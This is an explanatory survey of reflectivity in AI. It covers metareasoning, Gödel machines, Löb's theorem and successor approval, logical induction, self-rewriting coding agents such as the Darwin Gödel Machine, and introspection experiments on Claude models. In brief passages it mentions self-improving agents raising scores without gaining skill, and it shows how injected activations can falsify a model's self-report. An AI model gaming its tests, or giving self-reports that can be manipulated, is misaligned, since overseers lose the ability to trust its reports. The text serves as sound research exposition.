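Wong and colleagues came close to a test that could distinguish the two interpretations. Their stories about tug-of-war and canoe racing had nearly the same causal structure, but only the tug-of-war problems had been published before. Llama's answers matched people's less closely for canoe racing, as one would expect if it were imitating. But for the biathlon, which was also unfamiliar, Llama's answers matched people's as closely as the full system's did. The model they tested, Llama 3.1, also dates from 2024.

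A better experiment would start with relational models for which a program can calculate exact answers. Researchers would write each problem in two versions with the same structure and numbers, one about familiar things such as patients and symptoms and the other about invented objects and relations. They would then add objects, lengthen the chains and make it uncertain which names refer to the same object. If accuracy fell equally in both versions, the language models would have a general method that runs short of computation. If it fell much faster in the unfamiliar version, the language models would be relying on similar cases from training. Researchers would also need to run the test with and without coding tools, because a language model that writes and runs a probabilistic program is using an explicit model.

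## Reflectivity in theory: an agent that reasons about its own reasoning

A language model that answers a question by writing a probabilistic program also has to judge whether the program is right and whether to spend more time checking it. Such judgements belong to reflectivity, a word that researchers use for four different abilities:

- having a model of oneself, such as knowing which questions one tends to get wrong
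- trusting one's own conclusions, including those one will reach later
- deciding how much to think before acting
- changing one's own design

A system can have some of these without the others. Training changes a neural network's parameters even if the network contains no description of itself. People know a fair amount about themselves and can decide when to stop thinking, but they can't redesign their brains.

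The simplest theory of reasoning about reasoning covers how much to think. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each calculation as an action that takes time but may lead to a better choice. Suppose a navigation program can take a 30-minute route or another that, by its estimate, is equally likely to take 20 or 50 minutes. If it has to choose at once, it should pick the 30-minute route. If it first works out how long the other route takes, it will use that route half the time, and the average journey falls to ½ × 20 + ½ × 30 = 25 minutes. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it takes less than 5 minutes. But the program also needs time to decide whether to calculate, and more time to decide whether that decision deserves any thought. Practical systems stop this regress with a quick rule, which designers can write or the system can learn.

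Self-trust and self-modification are harder, and the Gödel machine needs both.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a second program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's whole initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which gives each possible future a value, usually its total reward. A program can contain its own full description without circularity, just as a program can print its own code.

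The searcher writes a candidate replacement program and tries to prove that

expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of continuing with the present one.

If it finds a proof, the machine hands control to the new program, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

This rule lets the machine pass up a small gain for a larger one, because the value of continuing with the present program includes any better rewrite that the searcher would find later. Suppose the searcher has found a rewrite that would bring a total reward of 110 but end the search. If the machine kept searching, it would find another tomorrow that brings 125. To accept the first rewrite, the machine would have to prove that 110 > 125, which it can't do if its axioms are true, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber calls the changes that pass this test globally optimal, though only relative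 to the axioms and the initial searcher. The rule also stops the machine from replacing its utility function with one that assigns huge rewards for nothing, because the machine judges every rewrite by its present utility function.

The machine can often show which option is better without calculating the value of either. Schmidhuber mentions a machine whose first problem solver is AIXItl, the computable version of Hutter's ideal agent. AIXItl needs an enormous set-up phase. If the environment gives a reward for each press of a lever, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing.

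Most useful changes have no such short proof. Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem implies that some real improvements cannot be proved at all, so the machine never adopts them. Schmidhuber replies that people face the same limits. They do when finding proofs, but they also adopt changes because they seem to work. Schmidhuber's earlier programs did this too, undoing any change to themselves that had not been followed by faster reward. He considered this method much weaker in theory, but it can use improvements that nobody can prove.

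The searcher uses a version of Levin search, so it has the same impractical constant factor. The machine can in principle speed up its searcher, but the slow searcher has to find the first proof. Someone must also write axioms about the environment, which is feasible for a computer chip but not for a hospital, where nobody could list the relevant facts in advance. No one is known to have built a Gödel machine that does useful work, and the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 uses tests instead of proofs.

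### Löb's theorem

A further problem arises if the new program will itself go on acting on proofs. Before switching, the machine has to show that those future proofs will be reliable. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, makes this surprisingly difficult. It applies to any standard system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

If the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P.

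By Löb's theorem, even a sound system can prove "if S is provable, then S" only for statements S that it already proves. Here "provable" means provable in that same system.

The argument uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then P is true." Gödel showed how to construct such sentences. Suppose the system proves that if P is provable, then P is true. It can then reason as follows:

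1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check that proof, so "L is provable" is provable too. Together with L, this gives a proof of P.
2. So if L is provable, P is provable. By the starting assumption, P is then true.
3. Step 2 has shown that if L is provable, P is true. This is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives P.

A system that endorses its own proofs of every statement therefore proves every statement, including false ones such as "1 + 1 = 3", and is useless.

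### An agent that cannot approve its successor

Now imagine an agent that runs a power plant and takes an action only after proving that the plant will stay safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a smarter successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It would like to argue:

1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved that the plant stays safe when it does so.
2. So for any action it takes, the statement "the plant stays safe if the successor does this" is provable.
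3. Whatever is provable from these axioms is true.
4. So the plant will stay safe.

To justify step 3, the agent would need to prove "if provable, then true" for every statement the successor might rely on. By Löb's theorem, it could then prove all those statements, including "the plant stays safe if the successor switches off the cooling". If its axioms are consistent, it can't prove step 3, so it can't approve the successor. The agent has the same difficulty in trusting the proofs it will find tomorrow, because the argument doesn't require the successor to be a new machine.

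The agent can't avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's actions in advance. An agent able to predict everything its successor will do is already as smart as the successor, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI. The agent has to approve the successor's way of reasoning instead.

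*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this "Löbian obstacle" and some partial remedies. "Tiling" agents approve successors much like themselves, so the pattern repeats.

One remedy uses a series of systems of increasing strength. If T is a set of axioms, T+1 is T plus the assumption that everything provable in T is true. An agent that reasons with T+1 can approve a successor that reasons with T, because Löb's theorem only prevents an agent from endorsing proofs in its own system. Similarly, an agent that reasons with T+100 can approve a successor that reasons with T+99, and so on. But each successor has weaker axioms than its predecessor, and after 100 generations the agent reasons with T and can't approve an equally strong successor.

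Another remedy keeps the axioms the same but puts a time limit, κ, on the goal. If the successor proves that the plant will stay safe for κ steps, the agent accepts only that it will stay safe for κ − 1. Losing this one step is enough to avoid Löb's theorem. Because the axioms don't specify the value of κ, every generation can use the same ones. However, the agent seeks safety only up to an unknown limit, so it could accept a plan that leads to disaster after that limit.

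These remedies apply to agents that reason with certainty. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended them to environments that are partly unknown but deterministic, and only very crudely to probabilistic ones. One obstacle is that new evidence can lower a probability but can't invalidate a proof. An agent with limited computing power also can't find the best possible successor. If it settles for any successor above a fixed standard, it may accept one much worse than itself.

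### Proof or statistics

Yudkowsky was interested in proofs because of how independent risks accumulate. If each of 100 self-modifications has a separate 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all of them is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A system might modify itself a billion times. To keep the total risk below 1%, each change could carry a risk of at most about one in 100 billion. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

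Proofs can keep the risks from accumulating in this way. If the only doubt is a 1% chance that the shared axioms are false, the chance of no failure stays at 99% after any number of changes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not expect realistic AI systems to use their formal logic. They had in mind something like proof for certain changes inside a computer chip, where events are almost completely predictable.

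Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, objected in an online discussion that MIRI separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, since almost any learning changes the learner and existing programs did this all the time. He doubted that an AI would need to prove its changes safe, or that it could. He suggested statistical guarantees instead, using supermartingales, a tool from probability theory.

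Benya Fallenstein of MIRI explained the idea using a quality score X, between 0 and 1, that reaches 0 only in a catastrophe and then stays there. Suppose the system makes a change only if the expected value of X does not fall. Since X is never above 1, its expected value can't exceed the probability that it is above 0. So

probability of no catastrophe by time t ≥ expected value of X at time t ≥ X at the start.

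A system that starts at 0.9 therefore has at least a 90% chance of never failing, even if every change carries some risk. For example, it can accept a 1% risk of catastrophe if success would raise X from 0.9 to about 0.909. It can't keep taking 1% risks forever, because X would pass 1 after about ten such changes. The risks therefore have to shrink, which prevents the steady accumulation of risk in Yudkowsky's example.

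Fallenstein objected that this restates the goal without showing how to reach it, because nobody knew how to measure such a score. Yudkowsky asked where the basic guarantees would come from. Statistical tests assume that future cases resemble past ones, and a system that has just become smarter may face very different cases. Steinhardt still thought the restatement was useful because it suggested accepting a risk only if it is expected to bring information that reduces later risks.

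The dispute was also about priorities. In a comment on the announcement of the tiling paper, one critic asked why proof-based agents should be a better model of self-improving AI than the Chinese economy or a chess program that adjusts its own settings. Yudkowsky replied that research has to start with a precise problem, and that a theory of self-replicating economies would interest him too. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, who ran a charity evaluator, met with MIRI, along with Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky opened by saying that the three of them often thought MIRI was making strategic mistakes, but that he didn't really know what it was doing or why.

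Steinhardt's view has better described how people build capable systems. Developers have trained a long series of increasingly strong models without proving that any of the changes were safe. But Yudkowsky's objection to relying on tests is still a serious one.

The 37% figure assumes that nobody can undo a bad change, which weakens it as an argument for proofs. If people detect and reverse nine out of ten bad changes, the risk at each step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises to about 90%. A proof also covers only the formal definition of safety that someone has written. The argument for proofs is strongest for changes that a system makes very often, without human review, to parts of itself that could hide the damage.

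### Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows

A theory of self-trust based on probabilities has to deal with logical uncertainty, which arises when a reasoner hasn't had time to work out what its knowledge implies. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. The definition of pi settles the digit, but someone who hasn't calculated it would sensibly put the probability that it is a 7 at 10%.

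Standard probability theory does not allow this, because it describes a reasoner that already knows every consequence of what it knows. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the basic rules of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so its probability must be 100%, and if the digit isn't a 7, the probability must be 0%.

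A navigation program may have every road and speed limit in memory without having computed which route is faster. Soares and Fallenstein argue that almost all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty of this kind, because it comes up whenever a system considers what a plan or a piece of software will do.

Researchers had long proposed ignoring an implication until someone proves it. But that leaves open what probabilities a reasoner should use in the meantime. For example, a good reasoner should notice that a program can't output both 0 and 1 for the same input, and give the two possibilities a total probability of at most 100%, even if running the program would take a year.

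### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. A slow process publishes new theorems every day, and the reasoner adjusts its prices. A logical inductor is a reasoner that satisfies this condition:

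No trading strategy that a program can carry out in a reasonable time makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

"Reasonable time" means polynomial time, so the computation allowed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Suppose that on day n the market prices the statement that digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a 7. This digit soon becomes too distant for any trader to calculate in time. If the price stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share of each statement and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents per share. Its total profit would keep growing, and it could limit its possible losses by waiting for earlier bets to settle before making more. The condition rules out such a strategy, so the price has to approach 10 cents, provided that the digits contain no pattern that a fast program can use.

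Logical induction uses a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee the bettor a profit. The full rule would require a reasoner to be safe even against a bettor with unlimited time to calculate digits of pi, and no real reasoner can meet that requirement. Logical induction requires safety only against efficient traders.

The algorithm that meets the condition works through a list of all possible trading programs, adding more each day. It limits each program's losses and combines the programs into a single trader, giving smaller weights to those further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. If this trader would buy a share at 30 cents and sell it at 40, there is a price in between at which it does neither. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the shares at once,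 as long as the trader's orders change smoothly with prices.

Many results follow from this condition. In the limit, the prices fit a single consistent probability distribution. If a program's outputs always stay within a certain range, a logical inductor learns this long before it could run the program on every input. Given enough time, it also predicts sequences at least as well as Solomonoff's ideal learner.

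A logical inductor can reason about its own prices without contradiction. It can, for example, price the sentence "Today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents." A share is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. Over time the price converges to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably predict whether it will be below 50 cents on a given day.

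It also learns to trust its future conclusions more than its present ones. If it supposes that tomorrow it will give a statement a probability above 90%, it gives the statement about 90% or more today. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, lists this trust among its main results. This trust gets past part of the Löbian obstacle, because the reasoner only has to learn that its future conclusions tend to be reliable, not prove that they are true.

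Almost all these guarantees are about the long run. A logical inductor could price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for the first million days, because changing the prices on a limited number of days gives no trader unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes computation, and they have no useful bounds on how quickly its beliefs improve. It also doesn't choose actions or decide which questions are worth thinking about, so it can't determine whether the navigation program should work out the second route.

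Logical induction is still the same kind of conceptual advance as Solomonoff's theory. Before it, researchers had a list of properties they wanted and didn't know whether one computable method could have them all. Logical induction defines precisely what it means for a limited reasoner to reason well, but it doesn't provide a method that an engineer could use.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

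In 2018 Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI popularised the name "embedded agency" for the study of agents that, unlike AIXI, are part of their environment. An experiment mentioned by Soares and Fallenstein shows why this matters. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation limited to the parts that seemed relevant would have left out those computers.

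One difficulty is working out what would happen if an agent did something it isn't going to do. Suppose a program has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. It looks for a proof of what it will get in each case, then takes the better option. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would take the $5. The part about the $10 would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So if the statement is provable, it is true, and the program's axioms are strong enough to prove this. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable. The program may find that proof first and take the $5.

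The same theorem can help agents cooperate. Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two programs cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If "both cooperate" is provable, each will find a proof and cooperate, so the statement is true. By Löb's theorem it is therefore provable, and they do cooperate. A program that always defects can't exploit either of them, because there is no proof that it will cooperate.

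These agents need to see the exact code. Soares and Fallenstein asked what an agent should do if the other player runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time, but they had no general answer.

Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agents predict one another with a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above a given level. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly at that level, in which case it may answer at random. Suppose a program queries whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" or always answering "no" would be wrong. But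 if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed and there is no contradiction.

A computer can compute better and better approximations to a reflective oracle, but it cannot determine when an answer is final. In 2024, MIRI shifted its main focus from this kind of research to public communication and policy.

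### What a working system would need

Any capable system has to handle logical uncertainty and decide when to stop thinking. It can do both with rough learned rules, and nothing in the theory suggests that it needs a logical inductor. It also needs to know some things about itself, such as how much memory it has left. For most tasks, this is ordinary knowledge about a computer, which the system can learn the way it learns anything else.

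An AGI does not need to overcome Löb's theorem. Mathematicians can't prove from their usual axioms that those axioms are consistent, yet they do mathematics without such a proof. The obstacle would matter for a system that accepts a successor only after a complete proof of safety, and nobody has built a capable system like that. In the discussion of the tiling paper, one defender of the research agreed that nobody needs to solve the problem to build an AGI, but said it mattered for building a safe one.

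Soares and Fallenstein took a similar position on the rest of their agenda. They thought existing ways of reasoning about "what would happen if" were probably good enough for systems smarter than people, but that such systems might behave in undesirable ways. They wanted the theory because they didn't think extensive testing was enough when mistakes could be catastrophic. They illustrated the value of theory with chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because the position on the board does not determine a player's next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a program could search the tree of possible moves, which made clear what a practical chess program was meant to approximate.

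The comparison only partly supports their case. Practical chess programs followed Shannon's idea, but developers of language models made rapid progress without a comparable description of an ideal agent that is part of its world. The theory could still help people judge what these systems do. For example, if a tester finds that a model trusts its later conclusions too little, the tester can use logical induction as a standard to describe better behaviour.

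The remaining gap is most serious if AI systems begin to approve their own successors. Soares and Fallenstein considered leaving such theoretical work to AI systems, but warned against handing over a crucial task before people understand exactly what it is. A system that people can't yet trust to choose a successor is also a poor judge of what would make one trustworthy. People would need either a theory of self-trust that works with probabilities and limited computing power, or some way to keep checking the successors.

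## Reflectivity in practice: systems that rewrite or report on themselves

People who build self-modifying programs have mostly followed Steinhardt's advice and relied on evidence instead of proof. The best-known example is the program in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It rewrites its own code, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would, but it tests each change on programming tasks rather than proving that the change is useful.

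### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model (mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a harness written in Python. The first harness has only two tools, one that runs commands and one that views files or overwrites them whole. The agent can change anything in the harness but can't change the model's parameters. Over 80 rounds, the system repeats four steps:

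1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks one version of the agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. **Diagnose.** A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. **Rewrite.** The parent carries out the proposal in a copy of its own code.
4. **Test.** The new version tries 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, about 50 more. It joins the archive even if it scores worse than its parent.

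The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks the version solved and n is the number of its working children. A version that solves 50% of the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while one that solves 20% gets only 0.047. After ten working children, the better version's weight falls to 0.045, so the system is then slightly more likely to try the weaker one.

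Zhang and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages. They also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 20% | 14% |
| Best version, full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always choosing the best version as parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| First version makes every change | 39% | 28% |
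| No archive, only the latest version kept | 23% | 14% |

On the full set of Polyglot exercises, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive mattered most. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Self-improvement in the strict sense, where a better agent makes better changes, explains a smaller share of the gain. When the first version of the agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

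The changes were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to replace a single passage in a file, to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best, and to take earlier attempts into account. Some of the improvement carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the first harness solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the harness evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%, which is weak support for Zhang and colleagues' claim that the improvements are general.

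The language model, the tests, the instructions for the diagnosis, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping versions all stayed fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) therefore classifies the model and the test results as outside resources, and only the agent's code and its archive as the part that changes.

### Successors

Several later systems changed one of these fixed parts. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the rule for choosing parents. A version that scores well may have descendants that do poorly, so the system pools each version's results with those of all its descendants. Suppose version A solved 50% of its tasks, but A and its descendants together solved only 40 out of 100. Version B solved 40% of its tasks, but B and its descendants together solved 60 out of 100. The system would usually build on B.

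The Darwin and Huxley machines base each rewrite on one failed attempt. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also let the agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the family tree. They gave the Huxley and Mendel machines the same small open model, the same starting harness and the same budget of 200 evaluations.

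| | First version | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |

The two machines in the first row differ by only three tasks, which could easily be luck. The Polyglot gap of about nine tasks is more convincing. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the agent that the Huxley machine had evolved did worse than the one it started from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited them to few independent runs.

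*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the fixed instructions for improvement. In the Darwin machine, getting better at coding also makes the agent better at rewriting itself, because rewriting is coding. Getting better at writing poetry doesn't have this effect. A hyperagent therefore contains both the code that does the task and the code that decides what to change, and it can edit both. Its score at predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper rose from 0% to 71%, though it started at zero only because the first version gave its answers in the wrong format. A Darwin machine that people had adapted to the task by hand scored 59%, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

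The stronger result concerns learning how to improve. Hyperagents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics made substantial progress in improving a grader of olympiad mathematics, whereas the original version typically made none in 50 rounds. The evolved hyperagents had added a lasting memory and a record of their own performance. The model, the tests and (in the main experiments) the method of choosing parents remained fixed, and *Hyperagents* does not claim to show self-improvement that speeds itself up.

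Like AlphaEvolve, these systems needed no new concept by the tenfold-budget test. They became practical because language models could edit a large program without breaking it.

### What testing gains and loses

Nobody could prove that a better file editor will help Claude, because this depends on the behaviour of a network that nobody fully understands. Testing the editor doesn't require axioms about the network. It also avoids the Löbian obstacle, since the system evaluates a new version by its results without relying on that version's reasoning. The archive keeps every working version, so people can undo a bad change.

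These systems can't guarantee that a change is an improvement, partly because a version can score well by luck. Suppose 80 versions are equally good and each has an even chance of solving any task. On 60 tasks, the luckiest will typically solve about 39, or 65%, and a system that keeps the top scorer will record a false gain of 15 points. Zhang and colleagues reduced this error by testing their leading SWE-bench agents on 200 tasks. Such systems also sometimes raise their scores without becoming more skilled.

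Hidden tests help with both problems. The research agent AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after an evaluation it can't see, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026). *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that the agent's gains carried over to tasks unlike those it had evolved on, including weather forecasting. However, benchmark feedback doesn't guarantee progress. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent that received benchmark scores raised its result on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 12.4% to 18.0%, but its score on factual questions fell from 82.0% to 65.6%.

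Statistical tests can restore a weaker guarantee. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) cites several proposals for acceptance tests whose error rates hold no matter how often the system checks its results. Such tests use the theory of supermartingales, which Steinhardt suggested to MIRI. The tests limit the chance of mistaking luck for progress on a given kind of task, but they can't detect harms that don't show up in those tasks.

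Testing also omits the longer term, which the Gödel machine's rule took into account, because an ordinary test measures only how well the new version performs now. The Huxley machine's family scores are a rough substitute for a measure of long-term value. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true long-run value of each family could imitate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate this value from a limited number of tests.

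### Placing a concept in a model's activity

None of these agents needs special knowledge of itself. Each reads its harness as it would any other code, and in the Darwin machine another company's model made the diagnosis. Whether the network itself has self-knowledge is a separate question, and a model's account of its own thinking is poor evidence that it does. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. But when the model was asked how it got 95, its explanation was the standard school method of carrying the 1.

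A better test changes the model's internal state and checks whether its report changes too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes such experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025. To find the pattern for a concept such as dust, Lindsey recorded the model's activity just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and stayed coherent.

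Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Most other models did worse. Weak injections usually went unreported, and strong ones made the model incoherent. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed".

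### Self-report or learned guess

A correct self-report may be a guess based on text the model learned from. For example, a model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it would write the same sentence whatever was happening inside it. Lindsey therefore requires a report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and not to rely on the model reading its own output. He also requires the network to represent that it is in that state, but concedes that his experiments support this only indirectly.

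Several controls make it unlikely that the model was just guessing. Guessing would have produced false alarms. The injections did not produce extra yeses to unrelated questions, which suggests they had not made the model more inclined to say yes to anything. Lindsey also tested whether the model was claiming to detect a thought only so that it could talk about dust, by inviting it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The success rate hardly changed, at 18% of 50 trials.

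In another experiment, which did not mention injections, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, it said the word was intended and offered a reason. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using its earlier internal state to answer. The result also shows how easily someone with access to the network can falsify its self-report.

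Naming the concept is weaker evidence than detecting the injection, because a network pushed towards "dust" is more likely to write "dust" anyway. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models and found that the models can often detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it. This suggests a general ability to detect abnormal activity, which is useful for self-monitoring but much more limited than reading one's own thoughts.

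This introspective ability seems to come from the later stages of training. Lindsey found no net success in models that had only been pretrained. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* studied open models, and Macar, one of its two first authors, reports that the ability appears when developers train a model to prefer some answers to others. Lindsey's remark in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* that the ability "emerged without training" is compatible with this if he meant that nobody had trained the models to introspect.

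It is also unclear how much the ability matters in ordinary use. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, its answer suggested awareness of the concept after 2 of 50 injections.

### Representations a model can put into words

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the parts of a language model's activity that the model can report. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes its name from a theory that a small share of the human brain's activity becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically.

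Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how a small change in each input affects each output. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how a pattern of activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. If strengthening a pattern tends to make "France" more likely later, the lens labels the pattern "France", even if the model never writes the word. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such patterns the J-space.

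The model can use a pattern in the J-space for many purposes. Once "France" is active there, for example, the model can produce the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but it lost more complex abilities. These patterns therefore contribute to the model's reasoning, so its reports about them concern something that affects what it does.

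However, a concept can be ready for use in speech without meeting Lindsey's fourth condition, which is that the network represents that it is thinking about the concept. The J-space also doesn't settle whether a model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has them.

### Knowing what one knows

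For most users, the most useful thing a model can know about itself is when its answer is likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it rates as 70% likely to be right are right. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. The models did this well on familiar kinds of question, but their confidence was less accurate on new kinds. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and became less so after further training.

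Results OpenAI published in 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much a model's willingness to answer can vary.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The two models gave about the same number of right answers, which suggests they had similar knowledge. But when GPT-5 thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Withholding answers at random would have removed about half of its right ones, so it could probably predict, to some extent, which questions it would get wrong. OpenAI blamed overconfidence partly on benchmarks that score a blank answer no better than a wrong one, which rewards guessing.

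The learned-guess objection applies here too, since any well-read model could tell that a question about an obscure village is hard. In 2024, Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues tested this by training one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and training a second model on the first one's behaviour to predict the same answers. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, even when the second was more capable, which suggests that it had some information about itself that its behaviour did not reveal. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

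### Spending effort where it helps

Under Russell and Wefald's theory, a model should keep reasoning only while the expected improvement in its answer is worth the time. Early reasoning models fell well short of this. In 2024 Xingyu Chen and colleagues asked one such model, QwQ, for the sum of 2 and 3, and it worked out the answer 13 times. Across their tests, the first solution was usually right and the later ones added little. Related work in 2025 found that on hard problems, models instead dropped promising approaches too soon.

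Developers have since reduced the waste by rewarding short correct answers. This teaches a model to adjust how much it reasons to how hard a problem looks, much like the quick rule that stops an endless regress in the theory. The habit is imperfect, and companies still let users choose how much a model reasons. More reasoning doesn't always help. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra did better with no reasoning than at the low setting.

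### Which kinds of reflectivity exist

Of the four abilities called reflectivity, changing one's own design has the clearest practical success, but the agents change only their harness, meaning their tools and working methods. They do not retrain the network that does most of the reasoning. The improvements take a few weeks and are mainly on tasks that a computer can score. Models at the large AI companies help develop their successors, but people still set the direction of that work.

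Current systems have learned to decide how much to think well enough for daily use, though they are sometimes wasteful. They have only parts of a self-model. The most reliable part is calibration on familiar questions. The least reliable is noticing a disturbance in their own activity, which they do about one time in five under the best conditions.

Trust in one's own conclusions is the hardest part of reflectivity to find in existing systems. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers without outside feedback, and the models often changed right answers to wrong ones. Later training has made self-checking far more useful, but the large gains in coding and mathematics came where a program could verify the result. A self-rewriting agent likewise accepts a new version of itself because that version scores well on tests, and it has no grounds of its own for trusting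 the version's judgement on anything the tests leave out.

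## Candidates named since 2019: continual learning, learning from little data and world models

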